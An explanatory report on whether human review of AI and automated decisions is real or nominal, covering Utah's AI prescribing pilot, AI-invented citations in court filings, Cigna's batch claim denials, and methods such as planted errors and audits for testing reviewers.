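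In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The state later made it harder for the company to move to lighter review, requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines instead of 250 in total. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of birth-control pills could have led to lighter review of psychiatric drugs.

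### Loosening review without losing sight of errors

Critics doubt that an AI tool's good performance at first guarantees its safety later. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising medicine alone should meet very high standards and that he did not think it could meet them. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. She also considers Doctronic's liability for injuries unclear.

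Liability is a concern in the acne pilot as well. Each prescription carries a doctor's name although no doctor writes it, which could make that doctor a moral crumple zone. Utah's safeguards shift some of the responsibility back to the company. It must carry insurance or set aside funds to cover harm from the AI's clinical decisions, and it may not broadly disclaim liability in its terms of use.

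Loosening review also reduces the evidence that regulators need to decide whether to tighten it again. If Nolla's AI wrote 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 30. If an update then raised the error rate from 1% to 5%, a reviewer who caught 40% of errors would still have a 55% chance of finding none that month. Detection depends on the number of cases in the sample rather than the percentage, so a regulator should set a minimum number and return to full review after any significant update. The sample should be random and include answers the AI gave confidently, since reviewing only cases the AI was unsure about would never reveal that its confidence had become unreliable.

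Gradually loosening oversight suits acne cream prescriptions because mistakes are mild and soon become apparent, but it is much less suitable where one error can kill. If an AI made a fatal mistake in one case out of 10,000, doctors who reviewed its first 500 cases perfectly would have a 95% chance of finding no fatal mistakes. Utah's policy is to require more evidence as the possible harm grows and to keep emergency care and controlled drugs out of its prescribing pilots.

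## What happened where review and verification became mandatory

Utah's regulators started with full review because they did not know how often the AI would be wrong. In courts and health insurance, by contrast, a professional had to check and sign the work long before AI was used, so there is already a record of how well such duties work.

### The lawyer's duty to check

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a court filing to make a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers must verify what the AI produces, but how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, points out that the opinion also requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI.

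Some judges added standing orders, which apply to every case before them. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, however, considered a certification rule and declined to adopt one. Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, plan no AI orders either, but lawyers there who cite invented cases should expect sanctions, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). A certificate may remind a lawyer to check a filing, but a lawyer can sign it without checking anything.

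The leading English ruling is *Ayinde*, from June 2025, in which the High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources, even if somebody else did it. It also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not worked. Penalties can range from a public reprimand to proceedings for contempt of court.

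### Invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected less to their citing invented cases than to their later standing by the cases and submitting supposed copies of them. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

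The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), and 1,455 a year later, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a total of 2,203 by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer, but the number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 12 October 2026, by Vaquill's count.

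Britain has seen the same growth on a smaller scale. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025. By 2026 his collection had reached 100 entries, including suspected and disputed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). One recent incident involved a senior crown prosecutor. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the invented case came from an AI response during an internet search, which a policy forbidding lawyers to use chatbots would not have prevented.

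Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases that classed 53% as fabricated citations, which can be exposed by looking up the case name. Another 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations, which that check misses.

Penalties vary widely. In one bankruptcy appeal, a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for an "astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. The penalties were far harsher in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When ordered to explain, he filed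 a response with another false citation. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the judge entered judgment against his client in February 2026 and in October awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer. The client, who could hardly have been expected to check the brief, therefore bore the heaviest penalty.

Judges have made the same mistake. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on nonexistent cases. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. A month later two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders. They later told a US senator that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that both drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

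### Has the duty failed, or has AI use grown?

The number of known cases is roughly the number of filings prepared with AI, times the share that still contain an invented citation after any checking, times the share of those that a court notices and writes about. A rise in cases therefore doesn't by itself show whether lawyers have become more or less careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2% contain an invented citation, and courts catch half of those, which makes 100 cases. If there are 240 cases in the database the next year and courts now catch 60%, the share of briefs with an invention could have doubled to 4% on the same number of briefs, or halved to 1% while the number of briefs rose to 40,000.

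Some of the growth must come from greater use of AI. Lawyer Ex Machina, a newsletter on legal technology, summarises a March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, which found that more people have represented themselves in federal courts since generative AI appeared, and that filings from them have also increased. Detection has probably improved too, since opponents now know what to look for and can use software to find it. Newer models do not seem to have helped much. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

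Greater use of AI and better detection, rather than increased carelessness, probably explain most of the 15-fold rise in invented citations found in US lawyers' filings between 2024 and 2025. The duty to verify citations has not kept invented ones out of court, and whether it has reduced them is unknown.

There is no figure for the share of AI-assisted filings that contain an invented citation. Researchers have come close to measuring the equivalent in science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) checked references in scientific papers on a large scale and estimated how many more failed to match a real publication than would be expected without AI. Courts could draw a random sample of filings from each year, check every citation and ask the signers whether they had used AI. If the share fell from 0.5% one year to 0.25% the next, samples of 10,000 AI-assisted filings from each year would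 include about 50 and 25 with invented citations, enough to show a real improvement. The checkers would also need older filings for comparison, because *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that an automated checker found citation errors in briefs written before language models existed.

Even that would not show that the duty caused the improvement. Researchers could test this by comparing judges, since many federal courts assign cases at random and some judges have AI orders while others in the same court do not. If the orders work, the judges who issue them should see fewer fabrications. The law professor Oliver Roberts has proposed mandatory reporting of AI-related sanctions, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). That would produce a more complete count of known cases, but not the total number of filings needed to calculate a rate.

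### AI evidence without an expert

Courts also have to decide when a judge or jury may rely on an AI's output as evidence. In the US, a party who calls an expert must show under Rule 702 that the expert's methods are reliable. A party who submits a program's output directly, or has a technician present it, may avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such output.

The proposed rule is not in force and may never be. After public comment, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May to recommend no action for now, and revised the text for further study. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Critics of the published version feared that it would cover routine evidence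 such as location data and that poorer parties could not afford the experts, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to consult technology experts in the autumn, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

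The draft puts the burden of proof on the party who wants others to rely on the AI, before a jury sees the output. That feature is worth keeping whatever happens to the draft. Its suggested instruction to jurors that machine evidence can be wrong will probably do as little as other generic warnings.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The software compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged those that did not match Cigna's list. Company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

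That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full-time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code-matching technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine and mostly inexpensive procedures, and that nobody lost access to care because the review took place after treatment. The last point is fair, though patients could still be left with the bill. The doctor's part in the decision is the same whether or not the software counts as AI. The low value of the claims is a reasonable argument against having doctors read every file, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor made the decision. An insurer could instead pay such claims, or admit that software refuses them and offer a quick appeal.

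Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, including the argument that Cigna's plans promised a decision by a medical director. A Minnesota court ruled similarly that year in a lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a program that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. It let contract claims continue because policy documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Neither ruling determined what the insurers had done.

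The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, and critics of the program often quote this as its error rate. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be about 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and we don't know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far lower than 90%, though it could still be much too high.

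Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, software that helps an insurer judge medical necessity must consider the patient's own history and may not rely solely on data about groups. Only a licensed doctor or other competent clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances.

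Cigna's reviewers were licensed doctors, and California already allowed only licensed clinicians to issue such denials. Of SB 1120's requirements, only the duty to consider the individual patient might have changed their work. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. State insurance law also generally does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and most Americans insured through work are covered this way.

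Arizona's more direct law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent judgement and not rely solely on anybody else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner audit their use. Nebraska forbids insurers to make AI the sole basis for a denial. No published study seems to compare denials, appeals or review times before and after any of these laws. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether doctors now read the files before approving denials or still approve them unread, only slightly more slowly.

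### Telling a real check from a nominal one

The result of a real check depends on whether the AI is right. A reviewer who would have signed whatever the software produced has checked it in name only, however long the review took.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, sets four conditions for effective oversight in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, the power to override it, and intentions that fit their role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, failed the last condition. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but management targets rewarded volume, and many went out without proper review.

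The EDPS turned its guidance into a list of controls, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It is a self-assessment for EU institutions and expressly not a test of legal compliance, but it covers most of what an inspector would want to measure.

A very short time per case, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, can show that a review was nominal, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer properly checked the case. The checklist suggests a maximum workload per shift, which is harder to fake than recorded times because an inspector can divide payroll hours by the number of decisions.

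Override rates are easy to collect, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a rate close to zero may mean either excellent software or excessive reliance on it. Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. If such a system is wrong 5% of the time, an officer who overrides every wrong assessment and no others will have the same override rate as one who overrides one in 20 at random.

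**Planted errors** would distinguish those two officers. If 50 wrong assessments were mixed in with the ordinary ones, the first officer would catch all 50 and the second would catch two or three. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of luggage and telling the screener at once whether she caught them. An inspector of health insurers could add invented claims that the software rejects but a panel of doctors agrees the insurer should pay. Fifty errors would give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's catch rate, though. If she catches 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

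Logs record what the reviewer opened, what she changed and in what order. The checklist gives 10% of decisions as an example sampling rate and says the sample should include different outcomes. For an insurer, that means including denials nobody appealed. Spot checks within a file are less reliable. An inspector who looks up five random citations in a brief of 60 has a 75% chance of finding a fabricated one if there are 14, as in *Flycatcher*, but only an 8% chance if there is one. Using software to look up all 60 is a better use of the inspector's time.

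**Liability for the signer** gives the reviewer a reason to check only if somebody is likely to find the mistake. In court, the opposing lawyer is paid to look. A Cigna patient had to notice the refusal, doubt it and appeal, and the company estimated in a document quoted by ProPublica that 5% would. Even in court, fines alone may be too small to motivate checking. Only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a sum of money, and the median is $3,000. Suppose checking a brief costs $600 of a lawyer's time, there is a 10% chance that it contains an invention, and the court would catch half of those. At the median fine, the expected penalty is $150, so the lawyer needs other reasons to check, such as the risk of suspension, the risk of losing clients, and professional pride. Liability can also turn the signer into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.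 The demands on managers in *Ayinde* matter for this reason, and the checklist therefore includes an investigation of causes after a failure instead of a search for a scapegoat.

People will adapt to whichever of these an inspector counts.

| What the inspector counts | How to satisfy it without checking | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per case | Leave the file open | Logs of what the reviewer read, and planted errors |
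| Overrides | Overturn a few trivial or random cases each week | A second, independent opinion on a sample of overrides |
| Planted errors caught | Use obvious errors, or warn colleagues when a test is running | Errors chosen by the inspector from real past mistakes |
| Files opened and reasons written | Click through the pages and let an AI write the reasons | Questions to the reviewer about a recent case |
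| A signature | Sign unread when discovery is unlikely | Random audits, including cases nobody disputed |

Pay schemes can undo all of these measures. According to Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop*, employees who are paid for output will give less attention to whether the AI works well. An inspector should therefore ask to see the bonus scheme along with the logs.

A test with planted errors is the hardest of these measures to pass without reviewing the cases, provided that the organisation under inspection does not choose the errors. An insurer has an incentive to pick mistakes that its doctors will spot. The test also has to include correct refusals, because otherwise a doctor could pass by overturning every refusal.
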